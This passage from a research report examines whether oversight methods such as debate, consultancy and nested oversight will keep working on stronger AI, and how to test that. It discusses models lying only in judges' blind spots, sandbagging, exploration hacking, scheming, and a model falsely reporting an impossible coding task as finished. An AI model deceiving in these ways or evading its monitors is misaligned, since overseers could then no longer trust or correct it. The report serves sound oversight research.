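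In debate, the system being overseen supplies both debaters, so a stronger system argues better for both the truth and the falsehood. Engels and colleagues expected a flat curve for this reason. A flat curve therefore doesn't show that judges can resist a highly persuasive system arguing alone.

The judge's rising curve may partly reflect greater knowledge, a confound in many oversight experiments. The main debate results come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and a more capable judge already knows more of the answers. An Elo rating doesn't separate that knowledge from skill at weighing arguments. The trend also depends on the questions, even for a single protocol. The judge's measured skill rose on two other datasets but was mostly flat on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

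The overseen system's curve in Backdoor Code is steep because stronger models' entries were more likely to meet the game's basic requirements. Among entries that met them, those from stronger models were no more likely to escape detection. Scores will stop improving this way once nearly every entry meets the requirements, so a straight line may overstate how much stronger systems gain. But judges in other experiments did find stronger models' mistakes harder to detect, so the share of qualifying entries that escape detection could start to rise in Backdoor Code too.

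### Nested oversight

The forecasts in the table allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Each step has a smaller gap in ability than a single step would. But every step has to succeed, so if the steps are independent, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step:

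P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

For example, suppose an overseer with a general ability of 1000 oversees a system rated 1400. Skill in the game rises one point for each point of general ability, and at equal general ability the overseer is 400 points better at the game than its opponent. In a single step, the overseer's advantage exactly cancels the gap in ability, so it wins half the time. If a model rated 1200 is added as an intermediate step, each overseer is 200 points ahead in the game and wins 76% of the time. The chance that both succeed is 0.76 × 0.76, or 58%.

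The next table repeats the calculation for other advantages.

| Overseer's advantage at equal general ability | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 94% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| 200 points | 24% | 25% | 21% |
| None | 9% | 6% | 3% |

Extra oversight steps help when the game favors the overseer. When it doesn't, each step is likely to fail even if the capability gap between the overseer and the model is small, so adding steps makes a failure more likely.

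Engels and colleagues show that when both slopes are 1 and the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number of steps approaches the total gap × ln 10 / 400. This is the gap in logits, so each step should cover about one logit, or 174 points. For a gap of 1,500 points, the best number would be about nine. In Mafia, debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for one range of gaps and one step is best outside it, because the overseer's initial advantage disappears at higher ability.

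Long chains need very reliable steps. A chain of ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time succeeds only 60% of the time, and each step would have to succeed 99.9% of the time for the whole chain to reach 99%. Engels and colleagues multiply probabilities in the same way for oversight that developers repeat. If each round has a 10% chance of a failure that can't be undone, the chance of avoiding such a failure is below half after seven rounds.

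The study simulated only single steps of these chains. Engels and colleagues warn that in practice the steps may depend on each other, which could make errors grow or shrink along the chain. For instance, if all the models share a blind spot, one deception might work at every step. Failures would then tend to happen together, so multiplying the steps' success rates would understate the chance that the whole chain succeeds. But an early failure could also put a deceptive model in charge of the next step, and that model might help its successor.

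A larger problem is that the calculation treats winning a game as equivalent to making a model trustworthy. When a judge picks the right side of a debate, it learns the answer to one question, but not whether the debater will judge the next system honestly, which nested oversight requires.

### How far can fourteen models support a forecast?

The Arena ratings of the 14 models ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no overseer and opponent were more than 274 points apart. This is well short of 400 points, so all four success rates are extrapolations.

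Uncertainty grows quickly outside the tested range. For a rough calculation, suppose the 14 models are evenly spaced in general ability, and their ratings in a game scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of 50 points. The fitted line would have a 95% margin of error of about 29 points either way in the middle of the range, and about 186 points for a system 400 points above the strongest one tested. With that larger margin, a forecast of 50% success would be compatible with anything from 26% to 74%, even if the relationship were a straight line and the overseer's own rating were known exactly.

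The measure of general ability also adds errors. Arena voters may reward a model's style or friendliness as well as its competence. If style and friendliness accounted for a fifth of the variation in ratings and were unrelated to skill at the game, the fitted slopes would be about 20% too shallow. Errors related to skill would be worse. A model that is good at winning votes may also be good at persuading a judge, so part of the apparent effect of general ability would really be an effect of persuasiveness. Votes will also become less informative once people can't tell which of two very capable models gave the better answer, and forecasts would be most useful for those models.

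Engels and colleagues used the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to decide whether a curve should include a plateau. AIC equals 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters in the curve and L is the probability of the data under the fitted curve. A lower score is better, so an extra parameter has to improve the fit enough to offset the 2 points it adds. But if the plateau begins above the strongest model tested, including it can't improve the fit, and the straight line will have the lower AIC whether or not the plateau exists.

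A plateau in overseer skill can greatly change a forecast. Suppose skill rises one point for each point of general ability in both roles, and the overseer has a 200-point advantage at equal ability. An overseer should then win half its games against a system 200 points more able, at any level of ability. Now suppose instead that overseers stop improving at a general ability of 1400, just outside the tested range, while the systems they oversee keep improving. Data from models rated below 1400 would be the same in both cases, but an overseer rated 1600 would now win only 24% of its games against a system rated 1800, and an overseer rated 1800 would win 9% against a system rated 2000.

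The error could also go in the other direction, since the overseen system's skill might level off first. Under the double ReLU, a curve that is already flat can mean either that extra ability no longer helps or that models aren't yet able enough for it to start helping. The nearly flat curve for the overseen system in Wargames could mean either. The forecasts describe how oversight would go if every curve continued in a straight line.

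### Do more persuasive debaters help the judge?

Other studies plot the judge's accuracy against the debaters' persuasiveness, measured by how often they win, rather than against general ability. If judges are more accurate when both debaters are more persuasive, that suggests the protocol will keep working as debaters improve. Khan and colleagues used this method with stories hidden from the judge, and made debaters more persuasive by choosing the most persuasive of several arguments the model had drafted. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, instead trained the debaters to win.

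The debater was Llama 3 8B, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts. The debater trained by arguing against itself, and its reward was the judge's confidence in its side. Versions of the debater saved at different points in training then played a tournament on 433 questions about stories hidden from the judge. Based on their Elo ratings, the first version would win 31% of debates against an average opponent, and the last would win 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over the same span of training.

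The debater improved by about 1.5 logits on the Rasch scale. Judge accuracy averaged 77% across all versions, and near that level a 4-point rise equals roughly 0.2 logits. The trend was statistically clear, but a large gain in persuasiveness produced only a small gain in accuracy.

Training a lone consultant did not make the judge more accurate, although the judge sided with the consultant more often, in 50% of cases, up from 36%. Over training, debaters nearly doubled the number of quoted words in their speeches, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more.

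Arnesen and colleagues also tested whether each model's success carried over to another judge, GPT-4o, which they had not trained. Win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. This is a useful check on any trend in persuasiveness, because a model can raise its win rate by exploiting one judge's quirks, and there is little reason to expect future judges to share them.

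The evidence for this trend is narrow, however. The judge was a much more capable model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it could not read the story. Every debater was a version of the same small model, so the trend shows the effect of more training, which may differ from the effect of greater general ability. Much of the benefit also seems to have come from showing the judge both sides. Accuracy was 75% when the judge read arguments from two consultants who had not seen each other's, only 2 points lower than with debate. Arnesen and colleagues caution that stronger models might find strategies that confuse the judge. They also note that in Khan and colleagues' results, the direction of the trend is unclear for the strongest debaters, at the level of GPT-4. An extrapolation to stronger models would start from those debaters, so an unclear trend there is a weak basis for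 one.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues extended the method to protocols other than debate. Their vertical axis is the agent score difference, the extra reward an adviser earns by arguing for the truth. Their horizontal axis is the *expected agent score*, the reward an adviser can expect overall:

expected score = q × log p(true) + (1 − q) × log p(false).

q is the chance that the adviser argues for the true answer, and p(true) and p(false) are the judge's probabilities for the adviser's answer when it is true and when it is false. We can set q to one half, so that the adviser argues for a random side, or make q depend on which side earns the adviser more reward. In their small demonstration, the two scores rose together for debate and for a one-sided argument without questions, but there was no significant trend for consultancy.

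The result for debate follows partly from arithmetic. When two equally able debaters speak at the same time, p(false) = 1 − p(true), so both scores depend only on p(true). The table shows the effect of raising p(true) from 0.7 to 0.9.

| | p(true) = 0.7 | p(true) = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent score difference | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| Expected score, adviser always picks the truth (q = 1) | −0.36 | −0.11 |
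| Expected score, adviser argues for a random side (q = ½) | −0.78 | −1.20 |

The two scores rise together if the adviser picks the side with the higher reward, but one rises and the other falls if it picks a side at random. The same reversal happens with the squared-error scores that the experiment used. So for this kind of debate, the direction of the trend depends heavily on how we assume advisers choose sides. An outside measure of ability, such as the adviser's accuracy on a separate test, would avoid this problem. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues themselves say that a trend found with current models offers no guarantee about superhuman ones.

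A measure of persuasiveness is closer to what matters in a debate than an Arena rating is, and researchers can vary persuasiveness by training a model they already have. But they can't know how persuasive a future system will be until it exists, so a forecast still needs a second trend linking persuasiveness to general ability. Engels and colleagues' method includes that link but uses a cruder measure.

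### Checking a trend by backtesting

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* studied a training method that uses a lie detector to help oversee a model's responses. It reports that, with a detector that catches 99% of lies, the rate of deceptive responses that got past the detector fell from 34% to 14% as Llama models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The trend was noisier with less sensitive detectors. Because the comparison holds the detection rate fixed, it doesn't show whether lies become harder to detect as models grow, so the trend alone doesn't settle how well the method would work on stronger models.

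If that trend is extended to a model ten times larger, a straight line through the two endpoints, with size on a logarithmic scale, gives a rate of 6%. A straight line in log-odds gives 9.5%. For a model about 70 times larger, the first line gives a negative rate, which is impossible, while the second gives about 7%. A statistical test can confirm that the rate is falling without showing which line is right.

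*Backtesting* tests how well a method of extrapolation works. Researchers set aside the results from the strongest models and the hardest items, fit the trend to the rest, predict the results they set aside, and report the size of the errors. A good fit to the data used to draw the curve is much weaker evidence that the method works, because a flexible curve can fit almost any data.

A July 2026 study of chess-playing language models offers a pattern. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then improved some of them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Earlier work had described the gains from reinforcement learning with an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. Most of the chess runs were too short to show where the ceiling was, which is the same problem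 as the unseen plateau in the oversight games. The researchers therefore fitted a simpler formula to the part of the curve they could see:

R = R_ref + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref).

R is the share of puzzles the model solves, and C is the amount of computing used for reinforcement learning. R_ref is the value of R at a chosen reference amount of computing, C_ref, and B is the gain in R from each tenfold increase in C. The researchers predicted R_ref from how well the model predicted human moves before reinforcement learning, and B from the model's size and the number of games it had learned from.

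Shen, Li and colleagues tested the formula with leave-one-out validation. They fitted it to all the training runs except one, predicted the missing run, and repeated this for every run. The formula predicted the missing runs well. Each prediction also used one measurement from the missing run, the model's accuracy at predicting human moves, but this is available before reinforcement learning starts. The researchers still describe the trend for B as local, because it broke down on easy puzzles where the stronger models had nearly perfect scores.

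An oversight study could do the same by leaving out one model size at a time. It would have to remove every game that model played, as overseer or opponent, so that the fit used no information about it. The forecast could use the missing model's general ability, which researchers can measure without an oversight experiment, but not its skill at the game.

Leaving out each model in turn mostly tests interpolation, however, because most of the missing models lie between others. Suppose researchers have 12 models with general abilities from 1100 to 1375, spaced 25 points apart, and skill at the game rises one point for each point of ability until 1300 and then stops. A straight line predicts the missing model at 1200 almost perfectly, because its neighbors lie on the same slope. If the researchers instead fit the line to the eight weakest models and predict the other four, the errors are 0,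 25, 50 and 75 points. Errors that grow steadily in one direction are a sign that the curve has bent. A 75-point error turns a forecast of 50% into a result of 39%.

Researchers could find out which extrapolation fails by holding out strong models and hard items separately. They could fit the trend to weak models on easy items, then forecast results for strong models on easy items, weak models on hard items, and strong models on hard items. If the first two forecasts succeed and the third fails, the effects of model strength and item difficulty probably aren't additive. In their tests of coding agents, Ge and colleagues held out only new pairings of models and scaffolds that were each already in the fit. Predicting the results of a model stronger than any in the fit is a harder test.

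A backtest is also weaker evidence for forecasts that extrapolate much further than it did. If Engels and colleagues fitted their curves to models in the lower half of their ability range and predicted results at the top, the test would reach about 137 points beyond the models used for the fit. Success would be some evidence for forecasts over a similar distance, but much weaker evidence for forecasts about a system 400 points above the strongest one tested.

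Developers have released far stronger models since that study appeared in April 2025, so researchers can now test its forecasts. They could have the original 14 models oversee newer ones in the same games, choosing pairs 400 points apart on a common Arena scale, and compare the results with each of the four single-step forecasts. Testing the forecasts for nested oversight would take a further experiment, in which an overseen model that passes one step becomes the overseer in the next.

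## Why can a trend that fits the data fail on harder tasks?

Two formulas can agree wherever an experiment has data and disagree just beyond that range. Suppose a judge has ability θ = 0 on two-choice items with a = 1. One protocol adds a constant δ = 3 logits to the judge's ability. Another protocol's effect is the same up to difficulty b = 1, then falls linearly to zero at b = 3.

| Difficulty b | Judge alone | Constant effect | Fading effect |
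|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 86.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 1 | 63.4% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 1.2 | 61.6% | 92.9% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 86.6% | 68.9% |
| 3 | 52.4% | 75.0% | 52.4% |

If the hardest items in the experiment are at b = 1, researchers can't tell the protocols apart however much data they collect, and both would pass a backtest. Slightly harder items help little, because researchers would need about 1,300 verdicts at b = 1.2 to have an 80% chance of noticing the fade. At b = 2, they would need only about 40.

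Even the ranking of protocols can reverse. A protocol with a constant δ of 2 scores 86.6% at b = 1, below the fading protocol's 94%, but at b = 3 it scores 63.4%, which is 11 points above the fading protocol.

A forecast for harder items therefore depends on whether anything would make the effect fade. There are several candidates.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the debate about counting primes, the opponent wins by picking the half of the range with the false count, but a real opponent with limited computing power may not know which half that is.

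Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this is a practical problem. They had people debate physics questions before human judges, and changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a way to cheat. They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with only a few wrong steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one replies that an opponent who knew of a mistake would point to it.

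Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that it has prime factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. One of those claims is false, but an opponent who could always identify the false one would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, but they found no way to distinguish the dishonest physics arguments from honest ones, which were also long and depended on many steps. In the honest arguments they wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favor the right side.

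Writing out the whole argument for the judge to check may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's reasoning can be short even when the version a person could judge is too long to produce. The debate can then cover only a small part of the argument, and the judge has to trust the debaters to choose the right part.

A limit on how many steps a critic can check could produce the decline in the table. Suppose a critic can check 100 steps and a wrong argument contains one bad step. The critic always finds the bad step in arguments of up to 100 steps, but only a quarter of the time in arguments of 400 steps and a tenth of the time in arguments of 1,000. An experiment with arguments of 20 to 100 steps would show a flat trend.

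Existing experiments with AI debaters provide little evidence about this. Irving, who co-invented the debate method, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that models' exchanges lose accuracy and break down after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours. In the code experiments, a single failing input was enough to settle the question.

### Estimating instead of finding

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to locate the flaw. One system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim, marks its probability as too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. Human judgment settles the final subclaim. The prover gains when it correctly identifies the direction of the estimator's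 error, and gains more when the error is larger.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers four subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 75% chance of being true. The prover can't exploit the false subclaim without knowing which one it is, so it will probably pick a true one, where the estimator is off by only 0.25. If the prover repeats this strategy, the error in the next round is at most about 0.06.

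Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can limit any dishonest prover to a small average gain without using vastly more computing power than the prover. The bound on the estimator's computing power grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim per round, so the number of subclaims per round has to stay small.

Some honest arguments fail under this protocol too, because the estimator can assign low probabilities to many subclaims at once. To win, an honest prover needs a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong. In one of the paper's examples, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do. The claim would be false only if at least a quarter of the favorable studies were wrong, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 100 steps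 that must all hold, ρ is 100. If exactly one step always failed, each step could have just a 1% chance of error and the conclusion would still be certain to be wrong.

If the theory holds, prover-estimator debate should fail on hard tasks by rejecting true answers whose only available arguments are fragile. The true positive rate would fall while the true negative rate held up. This is safer than accepting false answers, but performance would still decline.

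The incentive for honesty may also be weak. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that minimum is 1/4,096, and training would have to respond to it despite much larger random variation.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models as prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions, with larger models checking the final subclaims. Training produced almost no improvement. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and the 1-billion-parameter prover barely changed. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

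Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives are structurally mismatched with what a model can learn through training, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their evidence doesn't establish this. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, the debates were shallow, and the experiment included no deliberately hidden flaws, as they acknowledge. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about obfuscation. It does show that a proof that honesty is the best strategy doesn't guarantee that a model will learn that strategy.

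### Mistakes that judge and critic share

A critic helps only when it catches an error the judge would have missed. Suppose each of them misses 20% of wrong answers. If their misses are independent, 4% of wrong answers get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do, and if they always miss the same answers, the critic adds nothing.

The correlation between the two models' errors could easily rise with difficulty, because mistakes on easy items may be mostly random, while those on hard items may come from gaps in what both models learned. Bowkis and colleagues list shared weights, training data and reward models as reasons to expect AI systems' errors to be correlated. They also warn that the pattern of correlation can change suddenly when a new model gains a new ability. They don't measure the effect, so its size is unknown. In the most detailed test of debate with smaller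 judges, the critic was a copy of the model it was criticizing, which is the arrangement most prone to correlated errors.

### Liars who choose their moment

In most oversight experiments, a model argues for a wrong answer because the researchers told it to, so it doesn't choose when to deceive. Models also sometimes deceive people without being told to. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples.

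A trend can mislead if researchers assign the lies instead of letting the model choose when to lie. Suppose a judge catches every lie on 90% of the questions and none on the rest. If researchers assign lies at random, the judge catches 90% of them. But a model that can recognize the judge's blind spots, and lies only there, is never caught. Stronger models would presumably be better at recognizing them, so a trend fitted to assigned lies could stay flat while the real risk grew. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sees the same weakness in the mathematical guarantees it hopes to obtain. These guarantees would allow a small failure rate. Standard learning theory treats the failures as random, but a capable model might control where they occur.

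### Underperforming on purpose

A model might also hide its strength during the experiment (*sandbagging*). In an oversight game without a guessing floor, an overseer that appears one logit ahead of its opponent wins 73% of the time. If the opponent was holding back by two logits, the overseer would win only 27% of the time against its full strength. Every point in the fitted trend may contain the same kind of error.

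Item response theory offers a partial check. A person-fit statistic measures how probable a test-taker's pattern of responses is, given the test-taker's estimated ability. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on 196 items that test whether models refuse harmful requests. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout the test or only on some items. They set the threshold for flagging a model at a level that would also flag 10% of genuine models.

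| When the model changed its behavior | Share flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category of harm | 90% |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
| On every item | 35% |

Person-fit misses most of the uniform cases because a model that changes its behavior everywhere looks like an ordinary model of a different ability. Comparing each model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of those cases, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of all three kinds. But the comparison needs an earlier estimate from when the model was behaving normally, which would not exist for a model that had always held back.

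The instructions made models look safer than they were, but a debater hiding its persuasiveness might leave a different pattern. The models also weren't trying to evade the check. A model that knew roughly how hard each item was could evade it by failing the hardest items first, so that it looked like a weaker model.

False alarms are also a problem. If 10 models in 1,000 were sandbagging selectively, a check with these error rates would flag about 9 of them along with 99 honest ones.

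### An ability the easy items never tested

Hard tasks may require something that easy ones don't. A reviewer of short bug fixes mostly needs to trace what the code does, while a reviewer of a system's whole design also has to weigh trade-offs. With two abilities, the chance of a right verdict becomes

P = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b).

If none of the easy items draw on the judge's second ability (a₂ = 0), the level of that ability, θ₂, has no effect on the data. A model with one ability will fit perfectly, and researchers will learn nothing about how the judge will do when a₂ is larger. If θ₂ is −2 and a₂ rises to 1, the judge does as badly as if the items had become two logits harder.

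Abilities that sound related can be almost unconnected. On Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' safety benchmarks, models' strictness in refusing requests had a correlation of 0.01 with their truthfulness. Irving told 80,000 Hours about an older example involving Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. No test on factual questions, however hard, would have revealed this problem. That was around 2022, and Irving acknowledges that generalization may improve as models do.

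### Tasks without agreed answers

Fuzzy tasks, where experts may disagree about what counts as success, have no answer key, so researchers may end up plotting reviewers' approval instead of accuracy. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates a model's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Approval could then keep rising while accuracy falls.

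In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) found a way to test judgment on one such task, evaluating research plans. They wrote up experiments from well-regarded machine-learning papers as proposals, then made a copy of each with one methodological flaw, such as tuning one method more than another it is compared with. The typical edit changed 2% of the text. Models had to choose the sounder version in each of 1,858 pairs. Each pair was shown in both orders, and a model had to choose correctly both times to get it right, so guessing would score 25%.

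Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 43%. Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of individual comparisons, but it scored lower overall because its choice often changed with the order of the options. Models often identified the flaw but then dismissed it, treating extra detail, openness about the method or common practice as a sign of rigor. On a harder subset, two of the models did much better when the researchers told them that one design was flawed, so a critic that directed a judge's attention might help.

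A reviewer of real research seldom has a sound version of a flawed proposal to compare it with. When models rated each proposal separately, Opus 5 gave the sound one the higher score 68.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. Every model did 4 to 19 points worse with separate ratings than in individual side-by-side comparisons. Extrapolating from a trend measured on pairs would therefore overestimate how well models judge single proposals.

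Even here, the labels are open to dispute. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate-level training check a sample and estimated that 86% of the pairs were valid. The reviewers upheld only 66% of the pairs that three leading models had all failed, compared with 93% of those that at least two of the models had got right. For most of the pairs they rejected, the reviewers agreed that the edit changed the experiment but not that it clearly made the experiment worse. So up to a third of the apparent failures on the hardest pairs may be reasonable disagreement, which better answer keys can't remove.

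People can also go wrong when they combine judgments that are each correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden aim). Suppose the odds of scheming start out even and each paper halves them. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and are worthless, the chance of scheming is about 5%. People could use an oversight protocol to judge every paper's reasoning correctly and still conclude that the chance is 0.1%.

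### Guarantees or trends

Researchers disagree about how much to trust a measured trend. UK AISI's alignment team argued in 2025 that experiments on current models may be too weak on their own, and that formally verifying a whole AI system may be too hard. The team favors combining experiments with *asymptotic guarantees*, which are proofs that a training process will meet a stated standard given enough data, time and network capacity. It also suspects that tasks people can easily oversee are unusually easy for alignment methods. If so, sandwiching experiments would not reveal the failures that matter.

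In 2026, Irving and members of that team helped start Resolution, a nonprofit whose founding announcement says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Irving expects something like a phase shift as systems pass human ability, and all existing data come from before that point. He told 80,000 Hours that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, had been more optimistic since their time together at OpenAI and expected a model trained on good behavior to generalize well when scaled up. Researchers who fit scaling trends to oversight games make a more limited assumption, that regularities among today's models will continue some distance beyond them.

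Past research gives the experimenters some support. Theorists noticed early on that the best play in a debate might be too hard to compute, but it took debates between people to show how readily a dishonest debater could exploit this. Proofs can also be wrong. A faulty definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of an early version of the prover-estimator paper. Three researchers who later became coauthors found and fixed the error.

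The two camps disagree less than the slogan suggests. Resolution aims for proofs that hold under stated assumptions about training, and for experiments that bring practice closer to those assumptions. It doesn't plan to prove guarantees for neural networks.

Validity theory, which psychologists developed to decide what conclusions test scores can justify, helps state what each camp has to show. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply it to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They call the step from a score on one benchmark to performance on other relevant benchmarks an *extrapolation inference*. This inference is supported if performance stays similar across related problems and kinds of data, and if scores on one metric are informative about scores on others.

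Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, models did 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better, but not about error rates elsewhere. Oversight decisions usually depend on the error rate, because a developer who knows only that debate beats consultancy can't tell whether debate is right often enough to rely on. The fading protocol shows that even a ranking can reverse.

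Anyone who extrapolates a trend therefore needs evidence that δ stays stable when the subject, the length of the arguments, the judge and the adviser's motives change. The evidence should cover the true positive and true negative rates as well as accuracy. It should also include direct tests for the causes of a fade, such as measuring how the correlation between the judge's and critic's misses changes with difficulty. Stability within the tested range isn't enough, because the fading protocol is also stable there.

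Relying on a guarantee requires evidence that its assumptions hold. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate assumes that true claims have stable arguments, that human judgment is right at the last step, and that training finds good strategies. A model could prevent the last of these by avoiding certain strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them, which UK AISI calls exploration hacking. Researchers will mostly test these assumptions on easy tasks, so they will still have to extrapolate to harder ones, but they will be extrapolating whether the assumptions hold instead of how accurate the method is.

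That can be a good trade when the assumptions are easier to check than the answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if the AI systems can't break their claims into stable parts that they can answer, the prover's average payoff will fall below a known threshold. In principle, researchers could see this without knowing any correct answers. But the test works only if the estimator plays well, because a dishonest prover can also earn a high payoff against a poor estimator. Guan and Hou's estimators never learned to play well.

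## How would one run an experiment built to extrapolate?

The design below is illustrative, and nobody has run it. It uses code review because hidden tests can supply the ground truth. Four AI judges of increasing ability review programs written by three stronger models, A, B and C, with C the strongest. Each judge sees a programming problem and one program, then accepts or rejects the program.

The experiment has three conditions. In the first, the judge works alone and sees only the problem and the program. In open consultancy, the model that wrote the program also argues to the judge that the program is correct. In debate, a second copy of that model argues that the program is wrong, and the first copy replies. The researchers instruct the models to persuade the judge or, better, train them to do so. Half of the programs are correct, so a judge that guesses or accepts everything scores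 50%.

### Write the prediction first

Before collecting data, the researchers write down a prediction and the result that would refute it. They predict that debate's effect, δ, will be the same for model C on the hardest problems as it was for models A and B on easier ones. If δ = 1 for the strongest judge on the easier problems, and the hardest problems are two logits above that judge's ability, the formula with a guessing floor gives a predicted accuracy of 56% for the judge alone and 63% with debate. The prediction fails if accuracy with debate falls below a limit fixed in advance.

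The 56% score for the judge alone is a separate prediction. If the judge alone instead scores 70% on the hardest problems, the difficulty scale is wrong, and the experiment hasn't tested debate at the intended difficulty.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, fixed their choices in a similar way when they tested AI reviewers on patches written by stronger coding agents. They used 32 cases to choose between two ways of presenting test results for each reviewer, then ran the other 122 cases once. They also reported three planned hypotheses that failed.

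### Build the item bank

The bank has 1,200 problems in nine bands of difficulty, one logit apart, from b = −5 to b = 3. The judges' abilities are −2, −1, 0 and 1. On the easiest band, even the weakest judge is right about 98% of the time. On the hardest, the strongest judge can work out the right verdict for only about one program in eight and guesses on the rest. The hardest band has 400 problems and each of the others has 100, because each verdict on a hard problem provides little information.

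For every problem, the researchers collect one correct and one wrong program from each of the three overseen models, 7,200 in total. They should choose problems published after the models' training cutoffs and have experts recheck a sample of the hardest problems for faulty tests.

Strong models seldom fail easy problems, so the researchers will have to make some of the wrong programs themselves. Guo and colleagues did this by deleting one essential piece of a correct patch, such as a branch that handles a special case, while making sure the code still ran. Planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones, so if they appeared only in the easy bands, judging would seem to get harder faster than it does. The researchers should plant some in every band and compare how often judges catch planted and natural errors.

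Natural errors can be subtle. In one of Guo and colleagues' cases, a patch to Django was supposed to reject any value other than true or false. It checked whether the value was in the list (True, False). Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the patch accepted 1 and failed the hidden test.

### Calibrate on separate runs

A panel of perhaps 30 other models attempts every problem several times, and the researchers fit a Rasch model to the results. This gives each problem a solving difficulty that doesn't depend on the four judges' verdicts. The judges then review the programs on their own in calibration runs, which the main analysis doesn't reuse. These runs measure the judges' abilities and show whether solving difficulty predicts judging difficulty. On the hardest band of problems the judges are mostly guessing, so the researchers must assume that the relationship found on easier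 problems still holds. A few dozen anchor items from an older bank would link the scale to earlier experiments.

Matching problems to models of suitable ability makes calibration only a little more efficient. In an example with four test questions, *Optimal item calibration in the context of the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test* (2024) calculates that random assignment needs 12.8% more test-takers than the best possible matching.

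Measuring the judges matters more, because a model's size is a poor guide to how well it judges. In Guo and colleagues' study, a reviewer with 235 billion parameters rejected 28% of the defective patches. One with 8 billion rejected 70%, but it wasn't better, because it also rejected 75% of the acceptable patches.

### Cross judges, items and conditions

Because AI judges retain nothing from earlier runs, all four can review every program under all three conditions, for a total of 86,400 verdicts. The researchers generate each consultancy and debate once and show the same transcript to every judge. They also randomly vary the wording of the judge's instructions among several versions.

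Having different judges read the same transcripts shows how an effect depends on the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a larger judge read the same code debates as the original one, and debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The debate score hardly changed, while the consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.81. Using the smaller judge's result to predict the larger judge's would have overestimated debate's advantage by more than a factor of four.

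Two checks on the apparatus take little extra work. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, and positive controls, which are conditions with a known effect. For the null test in this design, the researchers would run the judge-alone condition twice and expect no difference. For the positive control, they would show judges the hidden tests' results on some programs and expect a large improvement.

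### How many items does each comparison need?

The standard formula for comparing two independent groups is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

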